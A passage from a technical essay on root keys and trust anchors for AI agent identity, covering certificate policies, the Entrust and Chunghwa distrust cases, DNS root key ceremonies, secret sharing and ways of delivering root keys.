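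Four of the other documents are Internet-Drafts, which are not agreed standards. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The expiry dates were 16 September 2026 for King and colleagues' first version, 3 October for Beyer's, 15 October for the April version of ANS, and 3 December for the June version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft. Anyone building on one of these drafts should first look for a newer version.

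In the United States, the standards agency NIST is working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The questions in NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) include whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, which is much the same choice that the manufacturer faces. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice about the planned demonstration project. The centre has since published a summary of the comments. In mid-November 2026 it was still collecting feedback to settle the project's scope, as its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", here a name for AI in general.)

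Courtney and colleagues expect regulators to make verifiable agent identity mandatory, and cite the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a US request for public comments. This expectation seems premature, because a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system is very different from a duty to give the system a certificate.

### The manufacturer's choice

A good starting point is how far the agents will reach beyond their own organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the minimum governance that interacting agents can count on sharing. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share an agreed set of rules, or the agents may meet in the open with no central authority. The manufacturer has all three cases, since P and S work for the same company,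 S and Q work under a supply contract, and P may one day find a new seller online. The manufacturer doesn't have to use the same root for all three.

The manufacturer should be the root for its own agents. Only the manufacturer knows how much P and S may spend, and the holder of a root should vouch only for what it can know. Accountability is another reason to choose the manufacturer. If R certifies an agent that should never have existed, the manufacturer bears the loss and can find out which employee was responsible. Beyer's idea is useful here even without a protocol, because the company can record that the finance director approved P's limit. Attestation can help I decide whether the program asking for P's credential is the right one.

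The company should also consider what leaving a root authority would involve. If its agents' names are under its own domain, it can change software or issuing services and keep the names. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, an agent's name ends in its registry's suffix, as in abc.com.atiagent.cn, so a company that moves to another registry has to give every partner the agent's new name.

Revoking an agent is easy in this arrangement because its credentials soon expire and the issuer can decline to renew them. Revoking R is harder because it depends on when the supplier next fetches the manufacturer's bundle. If the supplier fetches it every 28 days, a thief could keep using a stolen root key for up to four weeks. The two companies should agree on a much shorter interval in the contract.

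To verify the supplier's agent Q, the manufacturer has to accept the supplier's root authority, R2. SPIFFE has a federation standard for this case, in which two trust domains exchange bundles and each remains under its own authority. The manufacturer should get the supplier's bundle when the two sign the contract, confirm the key through a separate channel, and file it under the supplier's domain name, for checking invoices only. It then assumes that the key is the supplier's, that the supplier certifies only its own agents, and that future bundles will come from the supplier. It doesn't have to accept anything R2 signs about other companies or about payments its own agents may make.

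With 200 suppliers, someone would have to confirm 200 keys, so a federation becomes attractive. The manufacturer would then rely on the federation's operator to keep out impostors, so it might keep direct arrangements with the few suppliers that receive the largest payments. For an unknown seller, a registered domain that has passed all the Gold checks may be the best evidence available. P should still give S a much lower limit for such sellers, because a fraudster with a look-alike domain could pass the same checks.

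## Documenting what the root may vouch for

When the supplier adds R's key to its trust store, its software starts to accept every chain that ends at R. The software cannot detect whether that decision was a mistake, because a fraudster's root also produces valid signatures, as does a test root that the manufacturer never meant outsiders to accept. People can examine the decision, but only if they know who made it, why, within what limits and when it is due for review. Without a record, the supplier may find in two years that the engineer who accepted R has left and nobody can explain why the key is there.

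The limits on what the root may vouch for have to be in a fixed format, because software applies them at every check. The rest of the documentation is for people, so it should be in ordinary prose.

### The record for software

Housley and colleagues defined TrustAnchorInfo, a format for trust anchors. The table shows its main fields and what the supplier might enter for R.

| Field | Contents | Supplier's entry for R | Effect of leaving it out |
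| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public key | The key and its algorithm | R's public key | Not allowed |
| Key identifier | A short label for the key, usually a hash of it | The hash of R's key | Not allowed |
| Title | A name for human readers, up to 64 characters | Manufacturer agent root | People see only the technical names |
| Authority name | The formal name that certificates give for their issuer | R's formal name | Software cannot use the anchor to check standard certificates |
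| Permitted and excluded names | Which subjects' names may appear in the chain | Permit manufacturer.example and names below it, exclude test.manufacturer.example | Every name is acceptable |
| Policy set | Identifiers of the certificate policies that the relying party accepts | The policy for purchasing and payment agents | Any policy is acceptable |
| Maximum chain length | How many intermediate certificates may follow the anchor | 2 | No limit |

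If an engineer enters only the key, its identifier and the authority name, the record still works, and by default it lets R certify any name, under any policy, through a chain of any length.

The chain length is easy to get wrong because the last certificate doesn't count. In the chain from R through I and P to S, the intermediates are I and P, so the limit is 2. If S certified another agent, S would become a third intermediate and the supplier's software would reject the new agent. With a limit of 1, the software would reject S itself.

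The policy set does not by itself exclude a certificate that has no policy identifier. To exclude one, the supplier must set a separate flag that makes an acceptable policy compulsory. Another flag stops the special "any policy" identifier from counting as a match. Both flags are off by default.

The format has no field for money. It does allow extensions, so the manufacturer and the supplier could define one for a spending ceiling, but other companies' software wouldn't recognise it. If they marked the extension as critical, software that enforces an anchor's limits would have to reject the chain if it didn't recognise the extension, according to *Using Trust Anchor Constraints during Certification Path Processing* (Ashmore and Wallace, 2010). This is safer than ignoring the ceiling, but it would stop trade with every partner whose software lacked the feature.

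### Whose limits apply

R's self-signed certificate can also contain limits, which R chose for itself. If the supplier's record and the certificate both give a value for the same limit, Housley and colleagues' rule is to use the supplier's value. A limit in the certificate applies only if the supplier's record has no entry for it.

This rule matters most after a theft. Someone who steals R's private key can sign a new certificate for R with no limits in it, and the signature will be genuine. But the stolen key can't be used to change the supplier's record, because the supplier wrote that record and R never signed it. The thief can still impersonate the manufacturer's agents, but not the supplier's bank. The same limits apply to anyone who steals I's key, since every chain through I also ends at R.

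Replacing a certificate's limit with the one in the supplier's record can loosen it as well as tighten it. If R's certificate allows two intermediates and the supplier's record allows five, the supplier's software will accept five. Housley and colleagues advise checking the two sets of values for conflicts. Individual applications may then narrow the limits further. If the record permits names under manufacturer.example and the invoicing program permits only payments.manufacturer.example, the program accepts only payments.manufacturer.example.

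The record has no effect if the software ignores it. Ashmore and Wallace point out that the main standard for checking certificates allows software to enforce an anchor's limits but doesn't require it. An intruder who can edit the supplier's trust store can also delete a limit without touching any key. The supplier should therefore protect the record as carefully as the key, and test whether its software enforces the limits. It can set up a throwaway root with the same limits as R, use it to certify an agent in the bank's name, and see whether the software rejects the certificate.

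### Policies, practice statements and audits

A name limit prevents R from certifying the supplier's bank, but it doesn't show how carefully R checks the manufacturer's own agents. Certificate authorities describe their checks in two documents, which usually follow the outline in RFC 3647, an internet specification from 2003. A *certificate policy* is a named set of rules about what a certificate is suitable for and what its issuer must do. A *practice statement* describes how a particular issuer follows those rules. For example, the manufacturer's policy might limit payment agents' credentials to 24 hours, and its practice statement would describe how authority I sets the expiry time and who can override it.

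RFC 3647 sets out the same nine chapters for a certificate policy and a certification practice statement, covering topics such as identity checks, revocation, physical security, audits and legal liability. Readers can therefore compare two issuers chapter by chapter. Each policy identifier in TrustAnchorInfo refers to a written policy, which links the software's record to these documents.

The managers of the internet directory's root also publish a practice statement, which covers, for example, who may take part in the ceremonies where they use the root key. Auditors examine the operation every year.

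Browser makers ask for more before they will accept a root. For Chrome, Google requires that a root's value to users exceed the risk of keeping it. Certificate authorities publish their practice statements and have independent auditors check them annually. They must list new intermediate certificates in a shared database, the CCADB, within a week of creating them. An issuer must revoke a certificate within five days if it doesn't match the issuer's own practice statement, and within 24 hours for some more serious faults.

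An audit provides assurance only about what is in its scope. Mozilla (2025), which makes the Firefox browser, found that several audit reports had left out certificates they should have covered, in some cases because the companies had misunderstood the requirements. Before reading an auditor's opinion of R, the supplier should check that R's key is in the list of what the auditor examined.

### How three certificate authorities lost their place

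In March 2024 Entrust, a large American certificate authority, learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its practice statement. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) lists what followed. Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates and refused to revoke the existing ones. It argued that the missing link did not affect security and that revocation would hurt customers, and it proposed changing the rule. It gave in after an outcry, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of the certificates it should have revoked within five days.

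Other failures concerned the practice statement itself. Entrust changed its certificates on 22 September 2023 but didn't update the statement to match until 22 March 2024. A version it published that day added a requirement to the wrong type of certificate. Entrust issued 6,008 certificates in the four days before it corrected the text. The certificates were as Entrust had intended, but they contradicted its published practices, so under the rules they counted as mis-issued. Entrust decided not to revoke them.

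Mozilla considered the original faults relatively minor and objected mainly to Entrust's response, because Entrust had been through something similar in 2020. A participant in Mozilla's public discussion listed seven commitments Entrust had made that year, including promises not to decide against revoking certificates, to plan to meet the 24-hour and five-day deadlines, and to test its certificates better. The participant showed that Entrust had repeated several of these promises in its June 2024 report.

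On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unmet promises and a lack of measurable progress. Mozilla followed on 31 July, with a cut-off of 30 November. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) wrote that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it had broken, and asked for commitments based on objective criteria that outsiders could measure. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called Google's decision disappointing and said the company was committed to improvement. Entrust kept part of the business by vetting customers for another authority, SSL.com, which took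 responsibility for issuing and revoking the certificates.

Certificates from before the cut-off dates remained valid until they expired. SSLMate's *entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* explains that this kind of cut-off is a way to wind down an authority that has fallen short but isn't immediately dangerous. It would be the wrong response to a stolen key, because a thief can backdate certificates. Google also let companies override the cut-off by adding Entrust's roots to their own trust stores.

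Google announced the next removals a year later, on 30 May 2025. Chrome would stop trusting certificates that Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to "patterns of concerning behavior" but doesn't name any incidents, so readers have to look for the evidence in the public incident reports.

In March 2024, Chunghwa Telecom found that its authority for government websites had issued 6,450 certificates with the wrong permitted uses. The company revoked them late, missed the deadline for its 2024 audit report, and in spring 2025 conceded another late revocation (Chunghwa Telecom, 2025).

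Netlock failed to list four intermediate certificates in the shared database within a week. On 21 June 2024 it promised to register the one it then knew about within five working days. On 9 July it uploaded four different certificates by mistake, and it listed the right ones only on 18 July. Meanwhile, a member of Google's team wrote that Netlock's reporting was falling into a "concerning pattern" and that Google had raised similar concerns 13 months earlier. The problem has continued since the removal, and Netlock missed a 72-hour reporting deadline in June 2026.

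Focus Taiwan reported Chunghwa Telecom's reply that no key had leaked and that it had only been late to adjust some procedures to Chrome's new rules. This may well be true, but browsers can stop trusting a root even when no key has been stolen. Taiwan's Control Yuan, a government watchdog, described a risk to government websites, financial trading platforms and companies' internal systems. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism*, the government had been warned in advance and began giving its websites certificates from a second authority in March. Jing (2025) pointed out in *Firefox agrees trust transition for Chunghwa Telecom eCAs* that Firefox restricted one of Chunghwa's older roots but did not reject the company as a whole.

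In the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), Google also warned both companies that it might remove them sooner, or limit the names they could certify, if they stopped following the rules in the meantime. The supplier can set the same kind of name limit in TrustAnchorInfo, and Google can impose one without the root authority's consent.

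Mozilla's handling of Entrust is the better model for someone drafting removal conditions. Anyone can compare the 2020 promises with the 2024 events and see whether Mozilla was right. Google's 2025 notice may have been equally justified, but a reader can't tell which failures were decisive.

### What the agent drafts require

Designers of systems for AI agents have so far written much less about this. King and colleagues go furthest, saying that each trust domain must define its anchors, the credentials it accepts, its rules for issuing and revoking them, and its audit records. They also want the policies at a domain's gateway to have version numbers and undergo governance review. Each log entry must identify the policy behind the decision. If S's payment later turns out to be fraudulent, an auditor could look up the exact rules under which the supplier accepted it.

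The four requirements don't include the name of the person who chose the anchor, the reasons for the choice, a date for reviewing it or the conditions for removing the anchor. A domain could satisfy all four requirements with a key that an engineer found on a website. The Agent Name Service draft and Beyer's proposal don't cover these items either, so anyone who sets up a root for agents today has to document them without a template.

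### A statement for the manufacturer

The manufacturer has perhaps a few dozen agents and doesn't need nine chapters. One page would do, and it could look like this.

| Manufacturer agent root (R) | Version 1, in force from 4 January 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The manufacturer. The finance director answers for R, and the head of security runs it. |
| Purpose | To let suppliers verify the manufacturer's purchasing and payment agents. |
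| Names covered | manufacturer.example and names below it, except test.manufacturer.example. |
| Powers it may grant | Ordering goods, approving invoices and paying suppliers under a signed supply contract. No borrowing and no changes to contracts. |
| Spending ceiling | $60,000 in total for each agent's credential. |
| Chain length | At most two intermediate certificates between R and the acting agent's own certificate. |
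| Signers | Any two of the finance director, the head of security and the company secretary, acting together. |
| Review date | The audit committee reviews R by 30 June 2027. This statement lapses on 31 July 2027 unless the committee renews it. |
| Removal conditions | Partners should remove R if the manufacturer reports the root key lost or copied, if it fails to revoke a certificate that breaks these limits within 24 hours of a complaint, or if this statement lapses. |
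| Acceptance | Each partner records who accepted R, on what date, and how they confirmed the key. |

The supplier copies the names and the chain length into its software's record but fills in the last row itself, because the manufacturer can't know why the supplier decided to trust it.

A good way to test such a page is to ask what an auditor could find that would prove each row false. For the names, the auditor can ask for every certificate issued by the authorities R and I and search for one outside the list. For the chain length, the supplier can create a test agent one level too deep and see whether its software refuses it. For the signers, the auditor can compare the log of the device that holds the root key with the office's entry records. A single signature made while two of the three officers were abroad would raise questions. The auditor can also ask the finance director whether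 she knows that she answers for R. The purpose is too general to disprove, so the auditor has to test the list of powers instead.

The spending ceiling fails the test in a different way, because it can be true and still not limit the manufacturer's total spending. Suppose the manufacturer runs ten purchasing agents, each with a one-day credential to spend up to $60,000. A fault affecting all ten could cost $600,000 by evening, and the auditor would find every credential in order. The manufacturer should add a ceiling for all its agents together, say $250,000 a day. Only its own auditor could check this combined ceiling, since the supplier sees only the payments it receives.

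The page lists who may sign, and signing leaves traces that an auditor can check. It also deliberately doesn't promise that nobody has copied the root key, because such a promise would only reassure people when an auditor can't show that no secret copy exists.

Two documents show how much the wording matters. Entrust's improvement plan of June 2024 included setting up a "cross-functional change control board", which Entrust marked as complete. A participant in Mozilla's discussion objected that nobody could tell what the board would decide or how to measure its success. By contrast, Chunghwa Telecom reported that a 2025 audit of Taiwan's government certificate authority found that its plan for revoking certificates in bulk was unapproved and didn't fully meet the requirements, for instance on activation criteria, targets and timelines. The auditor could establish this because the industry's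 rules set out what such a plan must contain.

### Whether anyone reads these documents

The objection that such documents turn into paperwork has some merit. Entrust's practice statement was wrong for six months, and Microsoft's was wrong for nine. In July 2024, while reformatting its practice statement, Microsoft PKI Services, the company's certificate authority, accidentally added that its certificates lacked a certain technical setting, which they had always had. Microsoft issued 100 million certificates that contradicted the statement while the error was in force. About 75 million were still valid when an outside researcher noticed the mismatch in April 2025.

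The rules required Microsoft to revoke all the affected certificates within five days. Microsoft replied that revoking them at once would produce revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which could stop software from checking valid certificates. It planned to revoke the affected certificates in batches over almost six months and expected many to expire before it reached them. A commenter on the incident report thought revoking them was absurd, "like recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual".

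The commenter is right that the typo endangered nobody, but an authority that may decide which of its own statements matter will tend to dismiss the ones it has broken. Entrust also argued that its missing links had no effect on security. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) lists this argument among the excuses that browser makers regularly hear and reject. Thousands of websites and billions of users depend on each authority, so a strict rule is easier to defend than a long argument about each case.

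Two companies with a supply contract can adopt a more sensible rule. They could agree that the manufacturer may correct a clerical error by telling its partners within five working days, but that any certificate that breaks the limits on names, powers, money or chain length must be revoked within 24 hours. They should decide in advance which faults fall under each rule.

People do read the documents. An outsider found Microsoft's error by comparing the text with the certificates, and a volunteer found Entrust's old promises. Few people read a practice statement from beginning to end, but one person with a reason to check a particular line can find a problem. Google encourages authorities to publish their policies in Markdown, a plain text format, so that readers can easily see what has changed between versions.

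The objection is stronger for the manufacturer than for a public authority. No researchers will study its one page, and a supplier that depends on its orders may hesitate to remove R whatever the page says. The manufacturer can partly make up for this with limits enforced by software and with drills. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* now requires certificate authorities to test their plans for mass revocation and have a qualified outsider assess them. Once a year, the manufacturer could send the supplier a test certificate that breaks one of the limits, and ask it to find its copy of the statement and reach the person who accepted R. The exercise would take an afternoon and show both companies whether the page still describes the root they are using.

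## Creating the root key and delivering it to those who rely on it

The manufacturer's statement describes a root key that doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to generate it so that nobody else gets a copy, and the supplier then has to receive the matching public key. Delivery needs as much care as generation, because a fraudster who gets the supplier to install the wrong public key can impersonate the manufacturer's agents without stealing the root key.

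### A key ceremony in order

Organisations with a lot to lose generate root keys at a *key ceremony*, a meeting at which staff follow a written script in front of witnesses. The best documented ceremonies are for the root of the Domain Name System. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds them through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), and publishes the records under the name of IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

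The private key stays inside a *hardware security module*, a device that signs data without revealing the key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the outsiders who take part, explains that these modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out how to make a new key:

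1. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both trained staff, enter the safe room together. Two more people, who each know the combination of a different safe, open one safe with the modules and another with the deposit boxes.
2. At least three *crypto officers*, volunteers from outside the organisation, open their boxes and take out smartcards in tamper-evident bags. Opening a box takes the officer's key and a second key that the administrator holds.
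3. The officers' cards activate the module, which generates the key pair.
4. Staff announce the public key's fingerprint, a hash of the key, to the witnesses.
5. Staff export the public key and make two encrypted backups for each site.
6. They switch the module off and load a backup onto every other module in the building.
7. Couriers carry two backups to the other site in sealed bags, preferably travelling separately, and staff load the key there at a later ceremony.

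The announcement in step 4 helps with delivery because it lets several outsiders recognize the genuine key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires staff to treat the key as compromised and never use it if the couriers lose track of a backup in step 7. A key also may not enter service until every site has it. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff generated the newest key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024 and imported it on 17 July. Its official start date is 18 July.

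Most ceremonies only use an existing key. There are usually four a year, at two sites. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* covers the latest, on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia. Anyone can download the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with a hash to check it against. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* covers the previous one, in August in El Segundo, California, where staff also destroyed two old modules.

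Recordings can show who opened a safe and what the operator typed, but not that the module generated the key at random or that its firmware has no back door. Everyone therefore still relies on the module's maker and the laboratory that certified it.

The DNS root key signs only a short list of keys, which includes the zone signing key that the company Verisign uses to sign the root's records. At a normal ceremony, the root key signs nine versions of this list, one for each ten-day slot in the coming quarter, and each signature is valid for 21 days. The root key then goes back into the safe. People who help control the root key are not allowed to help control Verisign's key.

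Authority I likewise lets the manufacturer use its root key less often. S's credential needs renewing every hour, which is too often to take R's key out of a safe each time. Authority I handles those renewals, so R's key is needed only to renew I's certificate, perhaps twice a year.

### Dividing control among several people

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current crypto officers for the DNS root, seven for each site. Another seven people hold shares of a recovery key, and 12 more are available as replacements. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Activating a module at a site requires any three of its seven officers, an arrangement engineers call an *m-of-n* scheme.

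The officers' cards only unlock a key stored whole inside the module, so they are useless if every module is destroyed. Staff therefore encrypt the backups under another key and split that key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret like this. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person splitting it picks a random number, say 3, and gives holder number *x* the remainder when 5 + 3*x* is divided by 11. Holder 1 gets 8, holder 2 gets 0 and holder 3 gets 3. Any two holders can use the same remainder arithmetic to find the line through their points and its value at *x* = 0, which is 5. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits her share for some choice of the random number. Real schemes use far larger numbers, and a scheme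 that requires *m* holders replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *m* − 1.

The threshold is a compromise between theft and loss. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of seven holders, independently of the others. The chance that he gets exactly three is

35 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.000258

where 35 is the number of ways to choose three people out of seven. Adding the chances of four or more brings the total to about 0.000264, or 0.026%.

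Suppose also that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the others need her. A 3-of-7 scheme fails only if at least five are missing:

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.000176

or about 0.018%. The table gives the same calculation for other schemes.

| Scheme | Attacker gets enough holders | Too few holders available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
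| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.026% | 0.018% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0000065% | 2.6% |

Requiring every key holder to take part is usually a mistake. The International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three trustees of its 2025 election to decrypt the result, and it had to void the election when one lost his key, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The DNS root's two thresholds look sensible by comparison. Officers have to meet every quarter, so that scheme favours availability, while a recovery should almost never happen, so it can be harder.

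PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of a dishonest group large enough to get through the controls at less than one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The officers alone don't achieve this. At 5%, the chance of three or more dishonest officers out of seven is about 0.38%. The rest of the protection comes from the administrator, the internal witness and the two people with the safe combinations. If two people can fill each of those four posts, the chance that a given post has at least one dishonest member is 9.75%, and

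0.00376 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 0.00000034

or about one in three million. Multiplying the figures like this assumes that one person's dishonesty has no connection with another's, which is doubtful for staff who share an employer.

### When the holders fail together

The arithmetic depends heavily on independence, as the DNS root's managers found in February 2020, when a lock jammed on one of their safes the day before a ceremony. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes about 20 hours of drilling over two days, during which the team worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late. All the officers were available, but none of them could reach the equipment until that one safe was open.

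Pandemic travel restrictions then affected the officers of both sites at once. If each site is unusable 0.018% of the time, the chance that both are unusable together is about three in a hundred million, but only if their failures are independent. The managers had chosen officers from around the world to make collusion difficult, and Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in such a recovery. Four officers sent their credentials to four stand-ins in Los Angeles, who were ICANN staff, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The officers followed by video and could interrupt. The team made nine months of signatures at once to avoid having to meet again that year, but released them to Verisign three months at a time.

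It was probably the best choice available, but for that ceremony one organisation held more than the three sets of credentials it needed, which the rule about outsiders is meant to prevent.

Shared equipment causes the same trouble. The managers generated a new root key in 2023 and abandoned it when its type of hardware module reached the end of its life, according to a timeline from the Finnish network operators' group NOG.fi.

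A small chance of a shared failure can add more risk than the holders' separate failures do. If there is a 1% chance of an event that keeps all seven holders away, the key is unusable about 1.02% of the time instead of 0.018%. If there is a 0.1% chance that the holders' cards all have a flaw an attacker can exploit, the risk of compromise rises from 0.026% to about 0.126%. Adding more holders with the same cards would not reduce the risk from a shared flaw.

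The officers are also less of a physical barrier than they seem, because their cards stay in the building and they take home only the keys to the deposit boxes. Staff had already drilled out the boxes of two officers who resigned. The policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, so anyone who has a card can use it. Staff with a drill would still have to get past the cameras, the alarms and the sealed bags without leaving a trace. Davies says the managers designed mainly to prevent *undetected* access, because they can replace the root key if they know someone has reached it.

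### Sigstore's version, and the manufacturer's

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, divides control among several keyholders without using a vault. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced that the first ceremony would be live-streamed on 18 June 2021. Five keyholders would each create a key on a hardware token and sign a file containing the project's first rules. Later changes need a majority of the keyholders, and the default in Sigstore's code is three of five.

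Relying parties check these signatures separately, so nobody assembles the root key in one place, and anyone can see which holders approved a change. A DNS root signature, by contrast, is a single signature that doesn't show how many officers were present. The disadvantage of separate signatures is that verifying software has to handle thresholds, whereas an ordinary certificate carries only one signature.

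Two of the first five keyholders worked for Red Hat, so an attacker inside that company might have needed only one more keyholder. The keyholders now rotate and come from various companies and academic institutions, according to Sigstore's *Security model*.

The manufacturer's statement lets any two of three executives sign. The table puts the risk of compromise at 0.12%, but the true figure is higher because the three executives have the same employer and probably the same IT department. It would be better to have five cards, require three of them to sign, and keep only two inside the company. Its law firm, accountants and bank could each hold one of the others. Neither a break-in at the company nor an order from its chief executive would then be enough to produce a signature. The manufacturer would have to issue a new version of the statement to make this change.

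The ceremony could take an afternoon, using a laptop that has never been online, two modules (one for each of two buildings), and a script. The manufacturer should invite someone from the supplier as a witness. The witness can write down the fingerprint when staff announce it and take it back to the company, which solves the delivery problem for that supplier.

### Four ways to deliver a root

Other suppliers will get the key in other ways, and each gives a fraudster a chance to substitute his own key. He might email a supplier a certificate titled "Manufacturer agent root" and hope an engineer installs it.

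*Preinstallation* avoids a separate delivery because the key arrives with the software, but users then rely on the vendor and on whatever protects its updates. In 2024, IANA asked software vendors and package maintainers to start distributing KSK-2024, about two years before its planned first use. Preinstallation works for a root that everyone needs, but no operating system vendor will ship a single manufacturer's key.

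*Comparing a fingerprint* over a separate channel suits two companies that know each other. One way the managers of the DNS root can check the keys Verisign submits for signing is to have a Verisign representative, whom the participants know, read the hash aloud over a speakerphone. The comparison has to cover the whole fingerprint, typically 64 hexadecimal characters, but busy people check only the first four and the last four. A fraudster needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to make a key that matches those eight, or about 72 minutes at a million keys a second.

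*Trust on first use* means accepting whatever key arrives at first contact, storing it, and raising an alarm if it later changes. SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers, made the method familiar. It protects against an attacker who tries to substitute a key after first contact, but not against one who is already intercepting the connection when the first key arrives.

AI agents can easily lose this protection, because if each new copy of an agent starts with an empty memory, each start is another first use. Suppose an attacker intercepts one first contact in a thousand. A company that keeps one shared record for all its agents runs a 0.1% risk of accepting a false key. With 500 fresh starts and no shared record, the chance that at least one agent accepts a false key is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The company should therefore hold the stored keys, rather than each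 agent holding its own.

*Downloading from a secured website* is the most convenient method, and it relies on the Web PKI.

| Method | What the supplier relies on | How a false root gets in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preinstallation | The vendor and its update system | A tampered installer or a mistake by the vendor |
| Fingerprint comparison | The person on the phone, and the source of the number | An impostor answers, or people compare only a few characters |
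| Trust on first use | Nobody interfering at first contact | The attacker is there first, or software accepts changes silently |
| Secured website | Public certificate authorities, the domain's registrar and the web server | A fraudulent web certificate or a break-in |

### How the DNS root's key reaches its users

RFC 9718, by Abley and colleagues, defines the trust anchor and mostly describes one small file on IANA's website. For each root key, the file gives an identifying number, the algorithm, a digest of the key, and the date the key becomes valid. It may also give an end date and the full public key. A program that has only the digest can fetch the key from the directory itself and accept it if the digest matches.

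Abley and colleagues give an example file that lists three keys. The first expired in January 2019, so a program should ignore it. The second has been valid since February 2017, and the file includes it in full. For the third, KSK-2024, the file gives only a digest. A program that works from digests will store two anchors. A program that needs full keys will store only the second key, so it won't be ready for the change to KSK-2024 even though it has read the file correctly.

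If a file contains both a digest and a full key and they don't match, programs must refuse that entry. This check catches accidents but not an attacker who replaces the whole file, because he can compute a correct digest of his own key.

Operators therefore need something outside the file to authenticate it. IANA offers a separate signature that chains to ICANN's own certificate authority, but this helps only operators who already got that authority's key in a trustworthy way. Everyone else can download the file over a secured connection and rely on the public authority that certified the website. Abley and colleagues acknowledge that cryptographic assurance for the file "now comes from the Web PKI or the ICANN CA". Software vendors who compare their copies provide some informal support.

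A new user may therefore rely on a commercial certificate authority to authenticate the DNS root key, even though vaults and officers protect the key itself. The dependence is also circular, because public certificate authorities often use the DNS to check applicants before issuing certificates. An attacker who tricked one authority into issuing a certificate for IANA's domain could serve a false root file to people installing it for the first time. The vendors' comparisons are a real defence against this, because an attacker would have to fool many vendors at once, over years.

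IANA's October 2025 policy still cites RFC 7958, which RFC 9718 replaced nine months earlier. The policy also requires the published checks to prove that the publisher holds the root's current or previous private key. One of the older methods did this by including a request signed with the root key. RFC 9718 dropped that method, and neither a web certificate nor ICANN's signature proves that the publisher holds either key.

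### Inherited anchors

An *inherited anchor* is one that a system depends on because the system's visible anchor was delivered through it. Abley and colleagues disclose theirs, but designers of agent systems often don't, or don't notice that they have one.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes names for agents that stay the same when an agent moves to another server. The purchasing agent P might have a name beginning agent://manufacturer.example/purchasing. The first part, manufacturer.example, identifies the "trust root", the organisation that vouches for P. The scheme is meant to work "without centralized control". To check P's credential, a verifier fetches the manufacturer's public keys from a fixed web address at manufacturer.example and stores them.

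That first fetch depends on the domain's registrar, the directory's operators and every certificate authority that the verifier's software accepts for websites. Rodriguez's security analysis covers false directory entries, stolen signing keys and eavesdropping on searches, but not a hijacked domain or a fraudulent web certificate, either of which would let an attacker publish his own key as P's root.

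A verifier that stores the key is still at risk after the first fetch, unlike with trust on first use, because the scheme has it fetch the keys again whenever it fails to verify a signature. An attacker who controls the web address for an hour can publish his own key there and present a false credential signed with it. When the check fails, the verifier automatically fetches the attacker's key. He can also alter the list of revoked keys, which is at the same organisation's web address. A simple fix would be to accept a new key only if the stored one has signed it.

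OpenID Federation keeps its signing keys separate from the Web PKI, so an attacker with a false web certificate can block or delay a member's signed statement but can't forge one. This protection begins only once a member has the operator's genuine key, so a member who copied that key from the operator's website still depends on the Web PKI.

### Tracing what an agent depends on

An engineer can find inherited anchors by working backwards from one decision, such as Q's release of $48,000 of goods after it verifies S's payment order.

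1. List everything that has to be genuine for the decision to be right, including software, updates and the time of day.
2. For each item, ask how it arrived and what would have made the system reject a false copy.
3. Repeat the question for each answer until it ends at a key or a person that nothing else vouches for.
4. Do the same for later updates, which may arrive by another route than the first copy.
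5. On a test system, remove each anchor and see what stops working.

For Q the result might look like this.

| What Q relies on | How it arrives | Where the questions end |
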